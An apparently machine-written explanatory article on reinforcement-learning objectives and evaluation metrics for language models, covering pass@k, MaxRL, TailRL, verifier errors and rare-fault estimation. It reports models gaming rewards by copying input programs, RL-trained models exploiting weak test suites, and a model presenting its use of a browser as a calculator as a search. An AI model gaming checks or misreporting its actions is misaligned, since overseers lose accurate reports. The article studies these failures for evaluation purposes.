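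On harder tasks, training at a larger k also improved pass@1. On an easier subset of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, Gemma2-9B's pass@1 stalled at 2% with ordinary training but reached 27% with training for pass@8. The share of training puzzles it solved at least once during training rose from 12% to 84%. The model occasionally succeeded on these puzzles, and PKPO gave those successes enough weight for learning to start.

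The credit in PKPO's less noisy version is never negative, which leaves some avoidable noise in the updates. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the credits in each group average exactly zero (*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, 2026). This reduced gradient variance by 77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher than with PKPO for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

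### Combining every k

PKPO requires a choice of k. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by adding up the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The 1/k cancels the k in the gradient formula, which leaves a geometric series:

Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k = Σ (1 − p)^(k − 1) ∇p = ∇p / p.

This is the gradient of log p. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a model when the correct outputs are known, maximises the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. The method is named MaxRL after it.

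With n samples per problem, the sum has to stop at k = n, so the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. The table compares this weight with those of other objectives. The GRPO figures assume large groups of samples.

| p | Mean reward | GRPO | Pass@8 | MaxRL up to k = 8 | MaxRL, all k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
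| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | under 0.000001 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

MaxRL emphasises hard problems about as strongly as pass@8 does, but still gives easy ones a weight of at least 1. GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1, and Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to GRPO's loss of coverage.

If c of the n samples succeed, MaxRL gives each success a credit of 1/c, whereas a basic mean-reward method would give it 1/n. A single success therefore gets as much credit as ten successes would get in total. If no sample succeeds, the problem contributes nothing. The practical version also subtracts the average credit to reduce noise, which makes the sum stop at k = n − 1. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise under mean reward, but under MaxRL it also changes the objective by adding larger values of k.

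Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than both the GRPO model's and the starting model's. A user with a perfect verifier would need 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples from the GRPO model as from the MaxRL model.

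They also trained a much smaller model on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO, a standard method that maximises mean reward, reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30, so a comparison after 10 passes would have favoured GRPO and RLOO.

### Extending the method to continuous rewards

Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, applies the same method to rewards with degrees of success. Since best-of-k is the average of pass@k over all reward thresholds t, TailRL maximises the average of log P(r > t) over those thresholds. Its gradient is

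Σ (1/k) ∇best-of-k.

To estimate it, the system divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples with rewards above that threshold. With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, all four samples share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, three share it from 0.2 to 0.4, and two share it from 0.4 to 0.6. The best sample gets all the credit from 0.6 to 0.9, so its total is 0.2/4 + 0.2/3 + 0.2/2 + 0.3, or about 0.52.

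| Reward | Share of credit, mean reward | Share, TailRL | Share, PKPO with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 57% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 6% | 0% |

These shares are from before TailRL subtracts the average credit. As with MaxRL, the number of samples sets the largest k in the sum.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on four tasks:

- **Locating objects in images.** The reward was the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. TailRL with 16 samples per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024, on both average overlap and best-of-1024. With equal numbers of samples, PKPO matched TailRL's best-of-1024 but had a much lower average.
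- **Finding the shortest path through a maze.** The starting models succeeded between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. At the low end, GRPO and RLOO didn't learn reliably, while TailRL did. PKPO also improved pass@1 there, but by less. The advantage over GRPO and RLOO shrank as the starting model got better.
- **Choosing where to click on a screenshot.** TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1 scores. TailRL then matched RLOO's pass@1024 with eight samples for a 3-billion-parameter model and four for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are reductions of 128 and 256 times, but RLOO's curve levels off early, so even a small gain in pass@k would produce a large ratio.
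- **Making C++ programs faster.** A rewritten program earned a reward equal to its speedup if it passed every test, and 0 otherwise. An exact copy of the input therefore earned 1.

The programming task produced the largest difference. Before training, 74.4% of the outputs from Qwen3-1.7B were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the original program, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs passed the tests, but the mean reward settled just below 1. Even the best of 1,024 samples ran at an average of 0.98 times the original's speed for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

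TailRL's programs failed more often, but its best-of-1024 speedup was 7.7 times. TailRL's mean reward during training also reached 2.92, almost three times the reward for copying. GRPO and RLOO had therefore failed to maximise mean reward, which is what they were designed to do.

For example, suppose that real attempts to speed up a program work 20% of the time and make it three times as fast. Their mean reward is 0.6, so training on mean reward will favor copying the program, which earns 1. Once the model only copies, it stops making the attempts it could learn from. The best of 16 real attempts would have an expected reward of 2.9, so an objective that includes larger values of k keeps the model making them.

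Measuring only the share of correct programs would have favored the models that had learned to copy. The results are averages over three training runs per method, and TailRL was still improving when training ended. The comparison did not include PKPO, so it doesn't show whether combining every k works better than choosing one large k.

### The case against pass@k as an objective

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a good diagnostic of exploration but a poor objective. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k means that the model can find correct solutions but rarely does so in a single attempt. But on any single problem, the gradient of pass@k points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1. Training on pass@k also provides no signal when every sample fails, which is when exploration matters most, and almost none when p, the probability that a sample is correct, is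 high. As the model settles on one solution, the extra samples become redundant and pass@k approaches pass@1.

The point about failed groups is correct, and the experiments by Qu and colleagues support it, but it applies equally to mean reward, so it is a reason to look for better ways of exploring rather than to prefer pass@1. The loss of signal at high p is a drawback only for someone who needs reliability. If the goal is to solve as many problems as possible with k attempts, it is sensible to move on from a problem that the model already solves half the time.

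Yu's argument about direction holds for each problem separately, but not for a whole training set. All problems share the same model parameters, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that training for pass@k can lower pass@1 in this way. If the updates for hard problems tend to hurt performance on the rest, the extra weight that pass@k training gives hard problems can reduce the average success probability.

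Suppose a training set has nine problems with p = 0.80 and one with p = 0.02. An update raises the hard problem to 0.12 and lowers each of the others to 0.78. Average pass@8 rises by 4.9 points because the hard problem improves and eight attempts still almost always solve the others. Average pass@1 falls by 0.8 points.

Barakat and colleagues derive the exact condition under which a small update that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. For each problem, they measure whether its update agrees with the overall update for pass@1, then average these scores using the pass@k weights. Pass@1 falls if this weighted average is negative. Increasing k makes this more likely when the hard problems are the ones whose updates disagree, but if every problem's update agrees, it doesn't happen for any k.

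They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The 95% interval for each change was about ±0.5 points. The cosine between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from +0.03 at the start of training to −0.25 at the end. The timing fits the explanation, but other features of the training may also have contributed to the drop in pass@1, because the model was compared only with its own starting point.

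Training for pass@1 also involves trade-offs between problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift of probability among solution strategies that many problems share. It proves that when different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem. If success falls on the hardest problems, the pass@k curves cross.

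### Ways to protect pass@1

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* that the two objectives don't have to conflict. They took models already trained for pass@1, trained them further for pass@k, and found that pass@k rose and pass@1 did not fall. When they then returned to pass@1 training, a 7-billion-parameter model improved further and scored higher on a set of puzzles than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which were much stronger general models.

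This shows that a loss of pass@1 isn't inevitable. It is consistent with the results from Barakat and colleagues, because whether training for pass@k lowers pass@1 depends on the model and the problems. Walder and Karkhanis also tried changing k during training, using k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. The final model had a higher pass@k than an ordinarily trained model at every k they tested above 1, with no loss at k = 1.

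Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of credit, with more weight on pass@k for problems that the model often solves. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that, for groups of 16 samples and k of 6 or more, this mixture was almost the same as multiplying GRPO's usual credit by the observed failure rate. Its benefits may therefore come mostly from giving easy problems less weight rather than from pass@k itself.

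*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps pass@1 as the objective and changes the updates to preserve the influence of rare correct samples. MaxRL never gives an easy problem a weight below 1, which should make a loss of pass@1 less likely. But it still gives hard problems more weight than easy ones, so the kind of conflict that Barakat and colleagues describe remains possible.

### Evaluating a model trained this way

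Training a model for pass@8 can raise its pass@8 but leave a user who makes one attempt worse off. In all four PKPO comparisons above for MATH and HumanEval, the model trained at k = 8 scored lower at one attempt and higher at two. A report needs both pass@1 and pass@8 to show the loss at one attempt and the gain of up to 10 points with more attempts.

The evaluator should therefore report the whole curve, starting at k = 1, and mark the k used in training. If k changed during training, the evaluator should also report the schedule. For MaxRL and TailRL, the evaluator should state the number of samples per problem, because it determines which values of k the objective includes.

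The comparison should include a model trained for mean reward from the same starting point, with the same data and number of samples. Comparing only with the starting model would not separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. A gain at the k used in training supports a claim about users who make that many attempts and can recognise a success. A claim of general improvement also requires gains at other values of k, including k = 1.

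## What the scores overstate and what they hide

Even correctly calculated scores can mislead. Pass@k at large k counts lucky guesses and wrong answers that the verifier accepts as successes, and it gives full credit for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Mean reward is less sensitive to luck, but it can rise while the model stops solving some problems, and rare harmful outputs barely change it.

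### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, its pass@k is 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%, which is about 19 of the 30 problems. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved the same number with 1,024 attempts.

A language model's flawed solution usually ends in a plausible number rather than one picked evenly from all 1,000, so lucky answers may be much more common than one in 1,000 on some problems and much rarer on others. Luck is also more likely when there are fewer possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. With 8,192 attempts, the model solved every problem, but guessing uniformly among the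 30 answers would already give a pass@128 of 99%.

One sign of guessing is a pass@k curve that keeps climbing at large k on problems with short numerical answers but levels off on programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. The evaluator can roughly estimate how often guesses match by coincidence by marking each problem's outputs against the answer to a different problem. This estimate misses guesses that use clues in the question, so the evaluator also needs to read the reasoning, starting with problems that have only a few successes.

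*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480.

The measure CoT-Pass@K counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If d of the n samples meet both conditions, the estimate is the usual pass@k estimate with d in place of c.

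Wen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the reasoning. It read each solution three times, looking for errors and missing steps, and gave a yes-or-no verdict each time. The researchers calculated the score under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, they found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

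This suggests that many of the starting model's late successes on AIME were lucky. But the pattern did not hold for every model. Wen and colleagues found no clear gap on AIME at large K, even with CoT-Pass@K, between the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning.

### How far to trust a model as judge

CoT-Pass@K uses a judge to check the reasoning as well as the answer, so the judge's errors can inflate the score. Suppose 10 of 1,024 samples reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the judge accepts bad reasoning 10% of the time. The chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If it does, the problem counts as solved at K = 1,024.

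Requiring three favourable verdicts would reduce this chance to about 1% if the judge's errors were independent. But the same model judges the same text each time, so if it accepts a mistake once, it will probably accept it again.

Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, mainly on problems where pass@K was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@K was zero. This can show whether the judge was right to reject solutions, but not how often it accepted bad ones. They also mention that their results could mean training taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

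In an earlier study, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check solutions with correct answers step by step for gaps in reasoning and errors of logic, calculation or concept. They then asked Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o to find the flawed solutions, and all three did poorly. The judge in the CoT-Pass@K experiments is a newer model trained for reasoning, so it may do better. The annotators also found flawed solutions from every model and sampling method studied, and these inflated pass@N more than the other measures.

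One result from Wen and colleagues doesn't depend on the judge. When they fine-tuned the starting model on solutions written by the trained model, its pass@1 on AIME nearly matched the trained model's. Fine-tuning on the starting model's own solutions worked less well. The trained model's reasoning therefore seems better in a way another model can learn from, although this doesn't show which model solves more problems at large k.

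Training doesn't eliminate flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and looked at problems that the model answered correctly almost every time after 400 steps. On a typical one, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the solutions with correct answers. The reward depends only on the answer, so when all eight answers in a group are correct, it gives no signal to improve the reasoning.

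### Verifier errors grow with k

A verifier that sometimes passes wrong outputs inflates pass@k, as lucky guessing does. If each wrong output has a 1% chance of passing, a model that never solves a problem will appear to solve it within 128 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^128, or 72%.

| Chance that a wrong output passes | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
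| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 72% | over 99.9% |

The table uses the same error rate for every problem, but a unit-test suite may be weak on some problems and sound on the rest. If the average of 1% comes from a 10% error rate on a tenth of the problems, false passes can add at most 10 points to the benchmark's pass@k, however large k is. The evaluator therefore needs to know both the average error rate and which problems have weak tests.

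Random false rejections matter most at small k. If a verifier rejects a fifth of correct outputs, a problem with p = 0.5 has an apparent pass@1 of 40% instead of 50%, but its pass@16 is still almost 100%. If the verifier rejects every correct output to a problem, because the reference answer is wrong or in an unusual form, the problem looks impossible at any k.

Verifiers can reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 verifier defects in one set of programming tasks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

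Answer checkers can be unreliable. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compared checkers on identical inputs and found that two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the test cases. Many of those cases had awkward formats, so the disagreement on ordinary model outputs may be smaller. Still, changing the checker's configuration between two evaluations can change the score even when the model is the same.

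False passes also limit what a user can gain from retrying. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are correct and that 1% of its wrong outputs pass the tests. A user who retries until an output passes will always get one eventually, but it will be wrong about half the time, because about half of all passing outputs are wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) credits earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues with showing that no amount of extra computation can raise this limit on accuracy.

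### How common false passes are in code benchmarks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for incorrect software patches that pass a task's tests. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the audit found such patches for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym.

Even if a wrong patch can pass a task's tests, models may rarely produce one. The audit compared results from 134 published submissions on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After adjustment for difficulty, models' pass rate was 7.6 points higher on the 11 tasks with confirmed weak tests than on the others, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

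Checking the patches that agents submitted gives stronger evidence. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It targeted parts of the code that the original tests had missed, and used plausible but incorrect patches to find further gaps. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously successful patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

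Some of the rejected patches could be correct if any of the new tests are too strict. But an error of this size affects pass@1 as well as pass@k, and the agents' ranking changed, so the error didn't affect them all equally.

Reinforcement learning can also make false passes more common, because a model trained against a weak verifier is rewarded for wrong outputs that pass and may learn to produce more of them. The rate of false passes measured on the starting model's outputs then underestimates the rate for the trained model. A gain that disappears when a second, independent verifier scores the same samples is a clear warning sign of this problem.

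Checking every success by hand would take too long, so the evaluator should start with problems that have only one success in 128 samples. If that success is a false pass, it changes the problem's estimated pass@128 from 0 to 1. One false pass among 100 successes has no effect on the estimate.

Testing the verifier on outputs known to be wrong also helps. If it rejects all 300 outputs in such a test, the 95% upper limit on its false-pass rate is about 1%. At k = 128, a 1% false-pass rate would still make an unsolved problem look solved 72% of the time, so a claim about large k needs a much larger test of the verifier.

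### Test cases counted as attempts

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simpler mistake. The pass@k estimator needs n complete attempts at a problem, c of which succeed. The software examined in the paper took a single attempt and used the number of unit tests for n and the number of passed tests for c.

Suppose an agent's program passes four of ten tests. The incorrect calculation, which counts each test as an attempt, gives a pass@5 of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5), or 0.976. A program that passes two of five tests gets 1.000, because only three tests failed and any group of five must include a pass. Both programs failed their task, and the second scores higher only because its task has fewer tests.

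Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by simulating three agents that each made eight attempts at ten tasks. The average pass@5 was 0.97 when they counted individual tests, but 0.04 when they counted complete attempts and defined success as passing at least 95% of the tests. Both methods ranked the agents in the same order.

The mathematical point is correct, but the size of the error comes from invented data. The faulty calculation was in the researchers' own evaluation software, and they don't name a published leaderboard that uses it, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

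A small test on real software shows why the share of tests passed can be much higher than the share of problems fixed. A coding agent made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but only one of the five fixed the problem. One unsuccessful patch passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour and failed both tests of the behaviour it was supposed to change.

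A benchmark that reports pass@5 after running each agent once may have made this error, because the data support only pass@1 when n is 1. Another sign is a score that changes when someone splits one test into several without changing the programs.

### Counting problems by reliability

Even with a perfect verifier and no guessing, pass@k is a poor measure of reliability. At k = 64, a problem the model solves with probability 0.05 counts almost as much as one it solves with probability 0.95.

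Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which p is at least τ. For example, Cover@0.8 is the share that the model solves at least 80% of the time. The coin-flip model, with p = 0.5 on every problem, has a Cover@τ of 100% up to τ = 0.5 and 0% above it. The all-or-nothing model, with p = 1 on half of its problems and p = 0 on the rest, has a Cover@τ of 50% at every τ above zero.

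The whole curve contains enough information to calculate the other measures. If G(τ) is the value of Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ.

For one problem with success probability p, G(τ) is 1 up to p and 0 above it, so the integral is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over problems gives the benchmark's pass@k. At k = 1, every threshold has equal weight, and the mean reward is the area under the curve. At k = 128, 99.9% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@128 is almost the same whether a model solves a problem 10% or 100% of the time.

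If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. The reverse isn't true. The coin-flip model beats the all-or-nothing model on pass@k at every k above 1, but it solves no problem more than half the time.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning algorithms on two kinds of algebra problem, then tested it on a third kind, integration. The algorithms included KL-Cov, which is designed to keep outputs varied during training, and PPO, an older standard algorithm.

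| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |

GRPO has the highest pass@1 and the largest share of problems solved at least 20% of the time. Its share of problems solved at least 80% of the time is 7 or more points lower than that of KL-Cov and PPO. The table has no error bars, so the differences of one or two points in pass@1 may not be real.

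Cover@τ also helps to interpret crossings between the pass@k curves of starting and trained models. On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model had the highest pass@k at large k, but it led in Cover@τ only at very small thresholds, and its coverage had fallen sharply by τ = 0.025. Uniform guessing among 30 answers would succeed 3.3% of the time, so success rates this low are weak evidence of reasoning on such a task.

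Choosing τ well above the guessing rate removes most lucky successes, but it also removes problems that the model can really solve, though only occasionally. Someone with a proof checker and a large budget may care about those problems. Cover@0.8 is therefore a poor replacement for pass@k when pass@k matches how people will use the model.

Cover@τ also needs a reasonable number of samples, because the evaluator must estimate p by c/n. The coin-flip model's true Cover@0.5 is 100%, but with eight samples per problem, only about 64% of its problems will have four or more successes, so the estimate will be far too low. The error is largest when many problems have p close to the threshold.

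### What a histogram shows

A histogram of success rates shows how many problems the model solves rarely, sometimes or almost always. Suppose training changes a model's results on 100 problems as follows.

| Success probability | Problems before training | Problems after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 50 |

The model now solves 30 more problems 90% of the time but can no longer solve 20 others. The mean reward doesn't show this loss, since it rises from 31% to 48%. Pass@128 falls from 88% to 69% despite the gain, and cover@0.2 stays at 60%. The histogram shows both changes, with more problems at success rates of zero and 0.9.

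Scores on individual problems can also reveal faults in the evaluation. A cluster of problems with pass rates near the guessing rate suggests that the correct answers were lucky guesses. A problem on which every model scores zero may have a wrong reference answer, and one that a very weak model always passes may have a broken test.

A histogram of per-problem success rates should have separate bars for exactly zero and exactly one. With few samples per problem, though, sampling noise widens the histogram and puts some solvable problems at zero.

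Histograms of per-problem success rates before and after training don't show which problems changed. If training lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0 on five problems and raises it from 0 to 0.9 on five others, the two histograms are identical. A scatter plot shows these changes if each point is a problem, with its success rate before training on one axis and after training on the other.

### Faults in one output out of a thousand

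Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding model's outputs contains a command that deletes the user's files. If the verifier gives these outputs a reward of 0, the mean reward falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But someone who uses the model 1,000 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one such output, and a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about 1,000 of them daily.

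Pass@k and best-of-k are even less informative here, because they depend only on the best of k samples. But if the evaluator counts the fault as the "success", the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one fault in k uses. A test with 100 samples would miss this fault 90% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single sample can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing bank details, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1. A separate model judged whether each response was harmful.

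| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which models looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

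The judge's errors accumulate just as a verifier's do. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful output even if none did. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, because a false-alarm rate above about one in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have flagged more than 17.9% of them. The judge could still make more mistakes on the other models' responses.

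### Estimating rare faults with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful responses more often. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = (1/n) Σ [π(y) / q(y)] h(y).

Here π(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of response y under the original and altered models, and h(y) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 200 of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, and that the original model was 4,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The weights π(y)/q(y) of the harmful samples add up to 200/4,000, or 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the original model's rate of harmful responses. Sampling 500 responses directly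 from the original model would probably find no harmful ones.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so the comparison doesn't test the method on the rarest faults. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it can give too low an estimate if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful response that the original does.

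A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues rephrased each request 25 times without trying to trick the model, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the version most likely to produce harm.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies the prompts instead and needs only the model's outputs. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, and 20% of the final prompts cause the fault, the estimated probability that a random prompt causes it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

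The experiments used as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested for very long or repetitive outputs rather than harmful ones. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results can help to compare models but don't show how often such outputs would occur in normal use.

### Forecasting faults across many users

A released model receives far more prompts than an evaluator can test, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful response to each prompt in a small test set, then forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

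If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for n prompts, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This is the pass@k formula with a different probability for each attempt. To forecast the largest values of p, Jones and colleagues convert each value to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test prompts, for example, they can estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

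Most of their tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, some of the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand.

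The probabilities were very small, so even these errors were less than two percentage points. The method was also more accurate than a simpler one that assumed a log-normal distribution. The simpler method was off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the more accurate method.

A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the responses contained key information about making a dangerous substance. The forecasts' average error was a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would have a success rate above 50%.

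The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test set shows how the extreme cases behave. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how the second assumption can be wrong. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 triggers a different kind of failure. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one, and a line fitted to ordinary prompts can't predict this failure, but a million users' prompts will include about ten.

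### Checking predictions after release

OpenAI has compared predictions of this kind with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last response with one written by a new model. An automated grader measured how often the new responses fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, then measured the same rates in real use after the new model's release.

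OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its simulation. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. In categories where OpenAI also had deliberately difficult test prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

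For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted the rates no better overall than assuming each would stay the same as in the previous model. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model, rather than to changes in what users asked.

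The method works best for misbehaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, so OpenAI still uses adversarial tests to look for failures that rare.

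## Reporting the result so that others can judge it

The evaluator knows how often each model solved each problem, but most readers see only an average, sometimes with a ± value. What they can conclude from it depends on how the evaluator describes the samples used to compute it.

### Scores without an error bar

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it reported a pass@1 of 79.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 samples per problem. It gave no error bar, but readers can calculate an upper limit on the standard error from sampling. Thirty problems with 64 samples each make 1,920 results, so the standard error is at most √(0.798 × 0.202/1,920), or 0.9 points. That is precise enough for a claim about one released model on these 30 problems, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

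*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives no error bars and doesn't mention seeds. During training, its method makes the model more likely to write words such as "Wait" or "However" at uncertain points in its reasoning, so that it tries more approaches. The paper reports pass@128 from 128 samples per problem, so each problem counts as solved or unsolved, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Multiplying an AIME score by 30, the number of problems, gives the number solved. A lead of 53.3% to 50.0%, for example, is 16 problems to 15.

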